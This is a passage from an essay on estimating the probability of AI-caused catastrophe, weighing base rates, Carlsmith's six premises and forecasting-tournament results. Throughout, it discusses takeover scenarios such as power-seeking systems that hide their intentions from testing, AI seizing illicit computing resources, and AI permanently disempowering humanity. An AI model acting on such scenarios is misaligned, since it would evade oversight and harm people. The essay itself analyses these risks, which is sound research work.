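To get from 0.1 to 2 percent, we need a specific reason to doubt that the old rate applies. One reason is that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues never meant their limit to cover dangers our ancestors didn't face. Applying it to those dangers would be similar to an error the physicist Lord Kelvin made when he used the Earth's heat to estimate its age. He got 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true figure, using a method that left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.

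### The objection from invented exceptions

The optimist's best reply is that anyone can invent a threshold at which the risk of extinction jumps. We could equally suppose that the historical rate holds until people clone a mammoth, or until the world's population reaches nine billion, and that the risk then rises to 20 percent. Both hypotheses fit the survival record perfectly. If we gave every such hypothesis a probability of 10 percent, the total would soon exceed 100 percent, so they have to share a small probability between them.

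*Privileging The Hypothesis*, by Yudkowsky and Nesov, describes the mistake the optimist has in mind. Detectives in a town of a million people are investigating a murder with no real clues, and one suggests considering whether Mortimer Q. Snodgrass did it. They have no evidence against Snodgrass in particular, so he deserves no more suspicion than anyone else in town.

The economist Robin Hanson applies a similar objection to AI in *this time is always different* (2026). People who worry about AI point out that it may be smarter than us, spread faster or lack DNA. Hanson replies that most of the many huge changes of the past few centuries were also unprecedented in some way, so these differences don't remove AI from the class of big changes that people have lived through. He accepts that each change probably carries some risk of huge losses, but before resisting one he wants "concrete reasons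 to expect it to be unusually bad". In *ai risk again* (2023), he wrote that alarm about automation has returned about every three decades since the 1930s, each time after impressive demonstrations, and that the fears of machines rapidly taking over all human work were wrong.

Suppose an optimist assigns a 5 percent probability to something new this century breaking the old pattern of low risk, and divides that probability equally among fifty candidates. AI then gets 0.1 percent. If AI would bring a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if it did break the pattern, it adds only 0.02 percentage points to the total risk.

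This argument supports a low figure for AI but does little to support a low figure for extinction overall. If the other 49 candidates are as dangerous as AI, the fifty together add one percentage point of risk, ten times the survival-based prior. To keep the total near 0.1 percent, an optimist must therefore argue that new things hardly ever break the pattern. The history of invention supports this only weakly, because surviving twenty dangerous technologies is almost as likely if each carries a 1 percent risk as if each carries a 0.1 percent risk.

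Optimists can also invent exceptions that favour them, such as that AI might eliminate the old dangers by deflecting asteroids and stopping plagues. This can reduce the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points, because the old rate implies only that much risk. Ten percent confidence that AI will eliminate these dangers would subtract 0.01 points, while the same confidence in the threshold hypothesis would add about two points.

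### Does evidence of powerful AI answer the objection?

Researchers worried about AI catastrophe can reply that they didn't pick AI at random, because there is independent evidence that it will soon surpass people. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI system in 2027 that does research better than the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They changed their forecast largely because METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, generalists with strong records of accuracy, had underestimated progress most. Many people who are sceptical about catastrophe also expect powerful AI this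 century.

Evidence about when AI will surpass people matters less than it may seem to. Under the constant-risk hypothesis, the old extinction rate continues whatever people build, even if AI surpasses them next year. Evidence about timing, like the survival record, therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the constant-risk and threshold hypotheses. It still raises the total risk estimate, because the threshold hypothesis adds risk only if people reach the threshold. With 10 percent confidence in that hypothesis, the total is 1.1 percent if AI has an even chance of surpassing people this century and 2.1 percent if it is certain to, so the best possible evidence about timing would roughly double the estimate.

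To justify the 10 percent itself, worried researchers need a reason to think that AI surpassing people would affect our survival. Engineers worry about a lorry's weight and not its colour, even if no purple lorry has crossed the bridge before, because they know what holds a bridge up. We know less about what has kept humanity alive, but the intelligence that put people in charge of other animals is surely part of it. A more intelligent AI would remove that advantage, whereas a cloned mammoth would not. The lack of DNA on Hanson's list would not remove it either, so it is more like the lorry's colour than its weight.

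That is enough to separate AI from most invented exceptions, though it doesn't show how much risk superior AI would bring. It also makes it hard to justify giving the threshold hypothesis less than 4.5 percent. An optimist who does so while expecting AI to surpass people must be more than 95 percent sure that being surpassed would leave the danger almost unchanged. But someone who thinks superior AI would bring a 5 percent risk can give that version of the hypothesis up to about 18 percent before the total risk reaches 1 percent.

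### What would settle the point?

More centuries without superior AI wouldn't provide evidence against the threshold hypothesis. Even surviving the first century with superior AI would provide little, because humanity would have an 80 percent chance of doing so if the hypothesis were true. Confidence in the hypothesis would fall only from 10 to 8.2 percent.

The two sides would learn more from events whose probability they sharply disagree about. Hanson, for example, expects the transition to an AI-dominated economy to take about a decade, with each company remaining small compared with the world economy. He thinks ordinary testing would have time to catch dangerous behaviour. The scenario he rejects requires one small project to become more powerful than everyone else combined while its system hides its intentions. If a single developer pulled far ahead within months, or if tests repeatedly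 missed hidden goals, that would count against his view.

The essay on non-canonical probabilities recommends that people with rival hypotheses choose such warning signs in advance, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Suppose both sides agree that this has a 60 percent chance of happening within a certain period if the threshold hypothesis is true, and 5 percent if the constant-risk hypothesis is true. If it happens, the likelihood ratio of 12 raises confidence in the threshold hypothesis from 10 to 57 percent, and the estimated risk of extinction from 2.1 to about 11 percent. If it doesn't happen, confidence falls to 4.5 percent and the estimated risk to just under 1 percent.

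Two sides that agree a warning sign is important would also need to write down in advance what it would mean, because they could draw opposite conclusions from the same event. The essay's example is a new AI model that finds many unknown flaws in software. A worried researcher might see a system that could break into anything, while an optimist might see a chance to repair the flaws before criminals find them. Likewise, if the $100 million theft happened and the authorities stopped it, an optimist could call it proof that people can control AI.

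## How much a plausible argument counts as evidence

Warning signs like these may take years to appear. Until they do, much of the case for expecting an AI catastrophe consists of arguments. The more often people produce equally convincing arguments for false conclusions, the less any one of these arguments should change an optimist's mind.

### The false-alarm rate of an argument

An argument has a likelihood ratio, just as a medical symptom does. Suppose an argument this convincing exists for 90 percent of true conclusions and 30 percent of false ones. The ratio is then 3, which raises a prior probability of 0.1 percent to about 0.3 percent.

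The 30 percent is a false-alarm rate, and nearly everything depends on it. If true conclusions always attracted a convincing argument, the ratio would rise only from 3 to 3.3. Lowering the false-alarm rate does much more:

| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | New probability, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 3 | 0.3% |
| 9% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 3% | 30 | 2.9% |
| 0.8% | about 111 | 10% |

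Reaching 10 percent therefore requires that fewer than about one in 120 false conclusions have an argument this good. That rate also depends on the reader. Experts who spot most flaws seldom fall for a bad argument, so it is stronger evidence when they find no flaws than when a beginner finds none.

### When false arguments sound as good as true ones

Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, says he can't tell good arguments from bad ones about ancient history. When he was young, he found Immanuel Velikovsky's revised history of the ancient world so obviously correct that he barely bothered to look for rebuttals. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the replies to them. He got out of this cycle only by reading other eccentric historians, some of them almost as persuasive, whose theories couldn't all be true because Noah's Flood could not be a memory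 of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

Those contradictions showed Alexander that false arguments could convince him, which no single book could have shown. If five incompatible theories all convince a reader, at least four of them are false, and the reader can know this without knowing any ancient history. Alexander decided to ignore such arguments and accept what professors of archaeology believe. When false arguments are as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior should not change.

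He limits this rule to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He is also glad that some people never learn to distrust clever arguments, because only they can discover that a basic belief is wrong.

The rule is hard to apply to AI. In ancient history Alexander could fall back on the experts, but many AI experts are themselves worried. Someone who distrusts every argument about AI still has to choose between humanity's record of survival and the experts' fears. Alexander's own high estimates of the risk suggest that he doesn't apply the rule to AI.

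Even a careful reader can overrate an argument by forgetting how it reached them. Suppose 100 people each try to build a case for some conclusion, and each has a 10 percent chance of producing a convincing one if the conclusion is true and a 1 percent chance if it is false. If we choose one person in advance and their case convinces us, the likelihood ratio is 10. But suppose they work independently and we hear only the best case. At least one person will almost certainly succeed if the conclusion is true, and the chance is still 63 percent if it is false, so the ratio falls to about 1.6.

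If someone could see all 100 attempts and only one was convincing, that would be evidence of more than 1,000 to 1 against the conclusion, because we would expect about ten to succeed if it were true. The successful argument is the same whether or not the failures are visible. Nobody knows how many people have tried and failed to make a good case for an AI catastrophe, so it is hard to correct for seeing only the successes. This selection also makes reassuring arguments look stronger than they are, since people who want to build AI have a reason to circulate the best ones.

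### Checking the premises

People who worry about AI could answer that readers can look for a false premise instead of judging an argument by how it sounds. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false.

Suppose the reader from the first example, who has moved to 0.3 percent, tests the argument's most doubtful premise. Arguments with true conclusions pass this test 90 percent of the time, and those with false conclusions pass 10 percent of the time. Passing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability to 2.6 percent. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality raises it to 20 percent. We can use past failures of similar arguments to set the starting probability, but not to distinguish an argument that has passed two tests from one that nobody has examined. Karnofsky's adjustment doesn't distinguish them either, unless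 the reader lowers the argument's expected error after each test.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reprints an example of this from the 2023 debate between sceptics and worried participants. The participants discussed an essay that attacked the premise that an AI would seek power whatever its goal. The essay granted that a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible might seek all the world's resources. It argued that real engineers would ask for many paperclips within a fixed time and budget, with little reward for extra ones. Such a machine might steal, evade taxes or injure people, but it would have no reason to end the world.

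A worried participant, under the alias Wesley, cited a mathematical paper showing that many kinds of agent with limited goals also tend to seek power. Eve, a sceptic, replied that this established only the smaller harms the essay had already admitted. Wesley agreed that this was the interesting disagreement, and suggested that in an extremely powerful system the same ordinary power-seeking could leave people with very little control. They didn't resolve the disagreement, but they narrowed it from whether limited goals make an AI safe to how much damage a limited goal can do.

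The reply only works if there is something to check. Blake, another sceptic, quoted a researcher's admission that AI risk can't be tested in either of the usual ways, by observation or by reliable mathematics. Rosenberg and colleagues report that theoretical arguments seldom persuaded the sceptics, who said they would change their minds after real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Some of the worried participants understood why. One of them, Stella, summarised the sceptics' objection as being that arguments with many steps, vague concepts and no direct evidence are, as a class, "often wrong".

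### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the best-known attempt to lay out every step of the argument. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could do with power over people. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have.

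He divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table shows his figures beside those of a group of superforecasters who rated the same premises in 2023. The "so far" columns show the running product of each set of probabilities.

| Premise | Carlsmith | So far | Superforecasters | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
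| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
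| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5 percent. He was least sure about the third premise. He expected it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek power in any situation, but thought developers might manage one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. Testing should also reveal many problems in advance, unless the systems hide them. For the fifth premise, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and falls far short of humans losing control.

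In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Modest increases in the individual probabilities can double a product like this. If the first five figures rise to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, the product is 10.4 percent. Carlsmith had found the same sensitivity. With pessimistic and optimistic figures for each premise, his answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

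His product is a direct estimate of the risk, not a likelihood ratio, so we can't multiply a prior by it. But we can calculate how much evidence it would take to reach his estimate. Someone who spreads the 0.1 percent evenly over a century starts at about 0.05 percent for the 49 years to 2070, and would need a likelihood ratio of about 108 to reach 5.1 percent. The prior might reasonably be higher for the catastrophes he considers, which include more than extinction.

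Carlsmith also gives two reasons to distrust his own judgement. The scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such specific visions are generally wrong. He also discusses AI mostly with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom already worry about it. He tried to allow for both problems in his figures but admits this is difficult.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed

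The forecasting company Good Judgment collected the superforecasters' ratings. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform and made their final forecasts in May 2023. They found the early part of Carlsmith's argument more plausible than he did, putting the probability that its first three premises were all true at 42 percent, compared with his 21 percent.

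Nearly all of the disagreement is about the later steps of the argument. Once AI systems have done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, Carlsmith's figures imply a 38 percent chance of existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' imply 2 percent. Combining his first three figures with their last three gives 0.1 percent, and the reverse gives 10 percent.

An optimist can therefore accept that dangerous AI is likely and still give a very low estimate of the chance of catastrophe, by trusting people to contain the damage. Carlsmith expects product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements after a serious incident, and he points out that high-profile nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to use less nuclear power. But such corrections could fail if AI improves too fast for people to learn from mistakes, or if systems behave well for years until seizing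 power becomes worth the risk.

These later steps are also the hardest to check in advance. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) links Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, including that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are still in training. Researchers can look for that knowledge in existing systems, but they can't run an experiment to find out whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into permanent loss of control. The final premise may not be a forecasting question. Carlsmith regards it as largely a matter of ethics, which made him less willing to defer to the superforecasters' estimate of 40 percent.

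When the superforecasters gave a single figure for all six premises being true, they said 1 percent, five times the product of their separate ratings. The long list of premises may have pushed the product too low. The gap could also come from averaging, because the figures are group medians, and multiplying the medians for each premise doesn't generally give the median of the members' own answers. On a question with fewer steps, they gave a 40 percent chance of human-level AI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6 percent chance that out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a higher figure of at least 2.4 percent, although over a much longer period.

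Carlsmith found the superforecasters' written reasons largely unpersuasive, and he didn't know how far to trust their record on questions about distant decades. He still lowered his confidence somewhat. He would have taken estimates as high as his as support, so to be consistent he had to count their low estimates against his own view.

### Can splitting an argument force a low answer?

Several critics thought that Carlsmith's method had biased his estimate downwards. Yudkowsky had already attacked the general method in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50 percent chance, which made Trump's overall chance about 2 percent. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's method he had a 25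 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that people make with such lists. First, when they estimate the probability of a stage, they forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened, or they assume it but don't adjust their estimate enough. A candidate who has unexpectedly won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the last two should look much easier. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid giving probabilities close to 100 percent, so every added stage lowers the total. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. If each stage gets 80 percent, six stages give 26 percent, ten give 11 percent and twenty give about 1 percent.

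The Trump example only partly supports the first complaint. If we accept the markets' 74 percent chance of passing both of the last two stages and leave the other four at 50 percent each, Silver's original estimate rises from 1.6 to 4.6 percent. Most of his doubt was about the first four stages, and one surprising candidate isn't enough to show whether those figures were unreasonable. Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky had called his estimate an egregious case. Kaufman replied that his figure for each step did assume the earlier steps had succeeded. He also wanted to see more examples of the method's results before anyone called it a fallacy.

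A comment printed with the essay shows how easy it is to make the mistake anyway. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that a frozen person would stay safely frozen. If that happened, it might be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make it more likely that someone would also develop the technology for revival. People miss this connection when they imagine the early steps succeeding by pure luck.

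Carlsmith knew about the objection. He estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and he checked his answer with a shorter list of three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product was again about 5 percent, though he admits that he was used to thinking in six steps by then. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that not splitting a claim is also risky, because it can hide how many things the claim requires.

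Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviewed the report in 2021 and also reduced the argument to three premises. He gave them probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent. Carlsmith got 5 percent from three premises, so the number of premises can't explain the difference. Soares thinks it far less likely than Carlsmith does that people will build safe systems or contain unsafe ones.

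A long list of alternative routes can have the opposite effect and make an outcome look too likely, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. Suppose someone lists ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a modest-sounding 10 percent. The chance that at least one happens is then 65 percent. If the right figure for each is 2 percent, that chance is only 18 percent.

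### Default success and default failure

Part of the dispute is whether to list the steps to catastrophe or the steps to safety. Teshi, one of the worried participants in the 2023 study, noticed that sceptics tended to say that several things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiplied their probabilities to get a low probability of extinction. Teshi called this "default-success" reasoning. The worried participants more often used what Teshi called "default-failure" reasoning, in which several things must all go right for humanity to survive, so the probability of survival comes out low.

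If each list has four items, each with a 50 percent chance, default-success reasoning gives a 6 percent chance of catastrophe and default-failure reasoning gives 94 percent. Yael, another worried participant, summed up the two sides' best arguments by writing that extinction "looks conjunctive", meaning that it requires many things to happen together, and that non-extinction does too. Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar split over the maxim about extraordinary claims, which both groups accepted but applied to different claims. The sceptics applied it to the claim that a species that had lasted so long would be wiped out, while the worried group applied it to the claim that people would go on surviving alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

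The online essay *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that it is reasonable to expect success by default in tasks people have practised, and failure by default in first attempts and in contests against a capable opponent. Flying is a practised task, and a crash often takes a combination of problems, such as bad weather, poor communication and a pilot who skips part of a checklist. A new computer program is a first attempt, and it may have several bugs, any one of which is enough to crash it. Computer security is an example of a contest. The essay notes that building an AI smarter than people would be a first attempt, and also a contest if its goals conflicted with ours.

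If default failure is right, the difficulty of predicting the future isn't reassuring, because most of the things we might have overlooked are further ways to fail. But one critic pointed out that default failure assumes a mistake would produce a superintelligence with more or less random goals, which sceptics deny. Another compared the situation to an imaginary bomb made from an undiscovered chemical, where the doubt is more about whether the chemical can exist than about whether anyone could defuse the bomb. The essay's author conceded that the framing alone shouldn't convince a sceptic and that the case needs specific reasons to expect failure.

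*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* applies the default-failure view to Carlsmith's report. It argues that he should ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of what it would take to cause one. The difference matters because a world that survives its first dangerous AI systems may still face later ones. If each generation of AI brought a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of one within ten generations would be about 40 percent.

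Optimists can better defend their position with the Swiss cheese model from accident research. *What are the odds?* (2025) describes four layers of protection, all of which must fail for a catastrophe to happen. Technical barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, the systems' goals might be harmless, or people might detect and disable the dangerous systems. If the layers fail independently and each has an 18 percent chance of failing, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent. For a risk of 10 percent, each would need a 56 percent chance of failing.

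But the layers may not be independent. Very fast progress would break through the technical barriers and leave less time for a ban, for research on goals and for building good detectors. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of progress so fast that each layer is 90 percent likely to fail, and that otherwise each layer has the same 18 percent chance of failing as before. The total risk is then about 6.7 percent, and almost all of it comes from the fast scenario. To defend an estimate near 0.1 percent, an optimist therefore has to show both that each layer is fairly reliable and that the layers are unlikely to fail together.

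## What forecasting panels have concluded and how they used base rates

Several groups of forecasters have tried to turn arguments like these into a single probability. The standard advice on how to do so comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, asks how likely an imaginary American family, the Renzettis, is to own a pet. Most people start from the description of the family, which mentions a small house, a five-year-old son and a grandmother who lives with them. Tetlock, like Kahneman, would first look up the share of American households with a pet, which was 62 percent, and then adjust for those details. The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they think of.

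*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* applies similar steps to AI and disease. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. When the experts assumed that AI language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, their median rose fivefold to 1.5 percent.

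With AI-caused extinction, people disagree about both the starting figure and how far the facts should move it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease, climate change or existential risk in general. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Hadshar's article on the AI results, written with the institute, reverses the numbers of superforecasters and experts, but its results table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which is too many for a group of 80.

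Ezra Karger, an economist who ran the tournament with Tetlock and others, describes its four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words.

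The organisers set aside money to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030, but a bonus due in 2100 would not motivate anyone. For the distant questions, they paid participants to predict what the others would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, reciprocal scoring worked about as well on short-term questions as paying for accuracy, and both worked better than paying nothing. However, the tournament's headline figures are participants' own beliefs about the distant future, for which they received no reward.

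The questions defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The table shows the median forecasts.

| AI-caused outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
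| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' odds of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were about six times the superforecasters', and their odds of extinction were about eight times as high. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would kill 10 percent of people, rather than whether anyone would survive if it did. The superforecasters who rated Carlsmith's premises in 2023 gave a probability close to his own that AI would do $1 trillion of damage. Together, these results suggest that people disagree most about whether a trillion-dollar disaster could grow into one that kills 800 million people.

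The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 (4 percent versus 2.13 percent), but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction (0.074 percent versus 0.38 percent). Dividing the medians gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about one in fifty nuclear ones. This difference could not have come from any historical record, so the superforecasters must have been reasoning about AI itself, perhaps including the possibility that it would hunt down survivors.

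### How base rates entered the arguments

Each team summarized its members' reasons, and Hadshar quotes many of these summaries. One team reported that some members thought killing nearly everyone would be so hard that extinction was very improbable "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". The team used almost the same words about the death of 10 percent of humanity. Yet humanity has never gone extinct, while the Black Death may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population. It is unclear from the quoted passages which past cases the team had in mind or what rate it took from them.

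Other sceptics instead used past predictions about AI as their reference class. They pointed out that enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made bold claims about human-level AI that didn't come true. These failed predictions are a fair reason to doubt that powerful AI will arrive soon, but they don't help to estimate how dangerous it would be if it did.

The more worried forecasters also used outside views. Some argued that even a fraction of the previous 78 years' improvement in computing would bring far more processing power within a couple of decades. Another team noted that specialised AI systems had often improved faster than experts predicted. Both sides could claim to be following Tetlock's advice, so it couldn't settle the argument.

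Most of the reasons Hadshar quotes are about mechanisms, not base rates. One team observed that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to tribes with no outside contact, which is more than the 5,000 survivors needed to avoid extinction. Another compared remote villagers to raccoons, which people don't bother to exterminate because they pose little threat. On the other side, a team suggested that an AI might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, regardless of the effect on living things.

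Some experts started from another person's estimate. Karger remembers one who relied on the figures in Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that these were just the beliefs of "one random philosopher". The superforecaster had a point, because a forecaster who starts from a published estimate is only adopting someone else's judgement, even if it can feel like using a base rate.

### How far the forecasts were from the survival record

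An extinction rate of 0.1 percent per century gives a survival-based prior of about 0.078 percent for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The next table shows how strong the evidence would have to be to move someone from that prior to each group's median forecast for AI-caused extinction. It also includes figures for the fifth of each group who best predicted other participants' forecasts.

| Group | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | Likelihood ratio needed from 0.078% |
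|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, best fifth at predicting others | 0.088% | 1.1 |
| AI experts, best fifth at predicting others | 0.24% | 3 |
| All superforecasters | 0.38% | 5 |
| All AI experts | 3% | 40 |

The forecasters reported their final probabilities but not their starting points, so these ratios show how strong each group thought the evidence about AI was only if everyone started from the survival record. A forecaster could also reach 0.38 percent by starting at 4.5 percent, the figure that Laplace's rule gives after 20 survived technologies, and dividing the odds by 12. Another could start from the superforecasters' own estimate for natural extinction, 0.0043 percent by 2100, and multiply the odds by 89. Both would agree on the risk with someone who started from the survival record, but all three would have given the evidence about AI very different weights.

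A constant extinction rate of 0.1 percent per century implies a risk of about 0.008 percent for the eight years to 2030. The superforecasters' figure for AI-caused extinction by then was about one-eightieth of that, but their figure for 2100 was about five times what the constant rate implies. They placed more than nine-tenths of the risk after 2050. Whatever starting point they used, they weren't just extending the historical rate, and they seem to have expected the risk to rise as AI developed.

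The superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted others' forecasts, ended up almost exactly at the survival-based prior. Hadshar notes that lower estimates went with better reciprocal scores among both superforecasters and experts. An optimist might cite this in support of the low estimates, but knowing your colleagues' opinions doesn't make you a good judge of extinction. The superforecasters outscored the experts overall only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. The best fifth of the AI experts was also only five people.

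### If human-level AI arrives

The superforecasters' low estimates could mean that they doubted powerful AI would arrive or expected people to survive it. To find out which, the institute later asked 78 of them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world just as profoundly.

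Assuming human-level AI, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1 percent. In the tournament, the same people had put AI-caused extinction at 0.225 percent, so the assumption seems to have raised their estimate by a factor of about 4.5. The estimate from the AI experts who answered rose from 2 to 6 percent, a factor of about three. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters gave 3 percent and the experts 7 percent.

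The increase may be smaller than it looks, because the later question asked about human extinction without mentioning a cause, and in the tournament the superforecasters had also put extinction from all causes at 1 percent. Anyone who read the later question literally may not have raised their estimate at all. But doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive can't fully explain their low figures, because even when they assumed it would, they thought humanity very likely to survive the century.

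### Debate without agreement

Before any discussion, the superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.5 percent, and the AI experts put it at 6 percent. By the end, the superforecasters were at 0.38 percent and the experts at 3 percent. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but only because the experts lowered their estimate by more than the superforecasters did. The experts' odds were still about eight times the superforecasters', down from about 13 times at the start.

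Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had no material effect on either side. They suggest this was because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong, rather than carefully updating on each other's evidence. The people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

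That is a reason to distrust confident long-range forecasts, but it doesn't show that the worried experts were wrong. For extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, the domain experts and superforecasters gave almost identical figures of about 0.004 percent by 2100, so the experts weren't simply more pessimistic about everything. Karger thinks a base rate may be easiest to estimate for this risk. The two groups agreed when they had a relevant record to work from, and they probably disagreed about AI in large part because they had no such record.

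Some of the gap may also reflect who took part. The organisers recruited experts partly through their own networks, and Karger says some had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. More experts than superforecasters dropped out. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join because they didn't think the risks were real. The medians reflect the views of people who volunteered, which may differ from those of AI researchers or good forecasters in general.

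### Small probabilities are easy to move

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. It then gave the same people the true probabilities of eight or ten rare events, but no new information about AI, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

People may have written 2 percent to mean "very unlikely", then learned from the examples what very small numbers look like. Or they may have taken the examples as hints about what sort of answer to give. When the researchers removed the smallest examples, several people chose the smallest number left. Karger says he isn't sure how to interpret this. At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts.

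The experiment raises a problem for anyone who relies on Tetlock's method. Seeing the rare events changed forecasts far more than anything the experts and superforecasters said to each other, even though those events weren't base rates for extinction. Asking people to start from 0.1 percent per century could have a similar effect even if the figure has nothing to do with AI. A badly chosen base rate can mislead forecasters as much as the vivid stories that a good one protects them from.

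Even experienced forecasters give small probabilities that don't quite add up. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, disease and natural causes sum to 0.47 percent, but their median for extinction from any cause is 1 percent. Other causes could explain the difference, and medians don't have to add up. But the gap is larger than their entire 0.38 percent estimate for AI, so the second digit of that estimate means little.

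### The 2026 expert panel

The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about global catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10 percent of people within five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' forecasts without either assumption.

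| Median expert's forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

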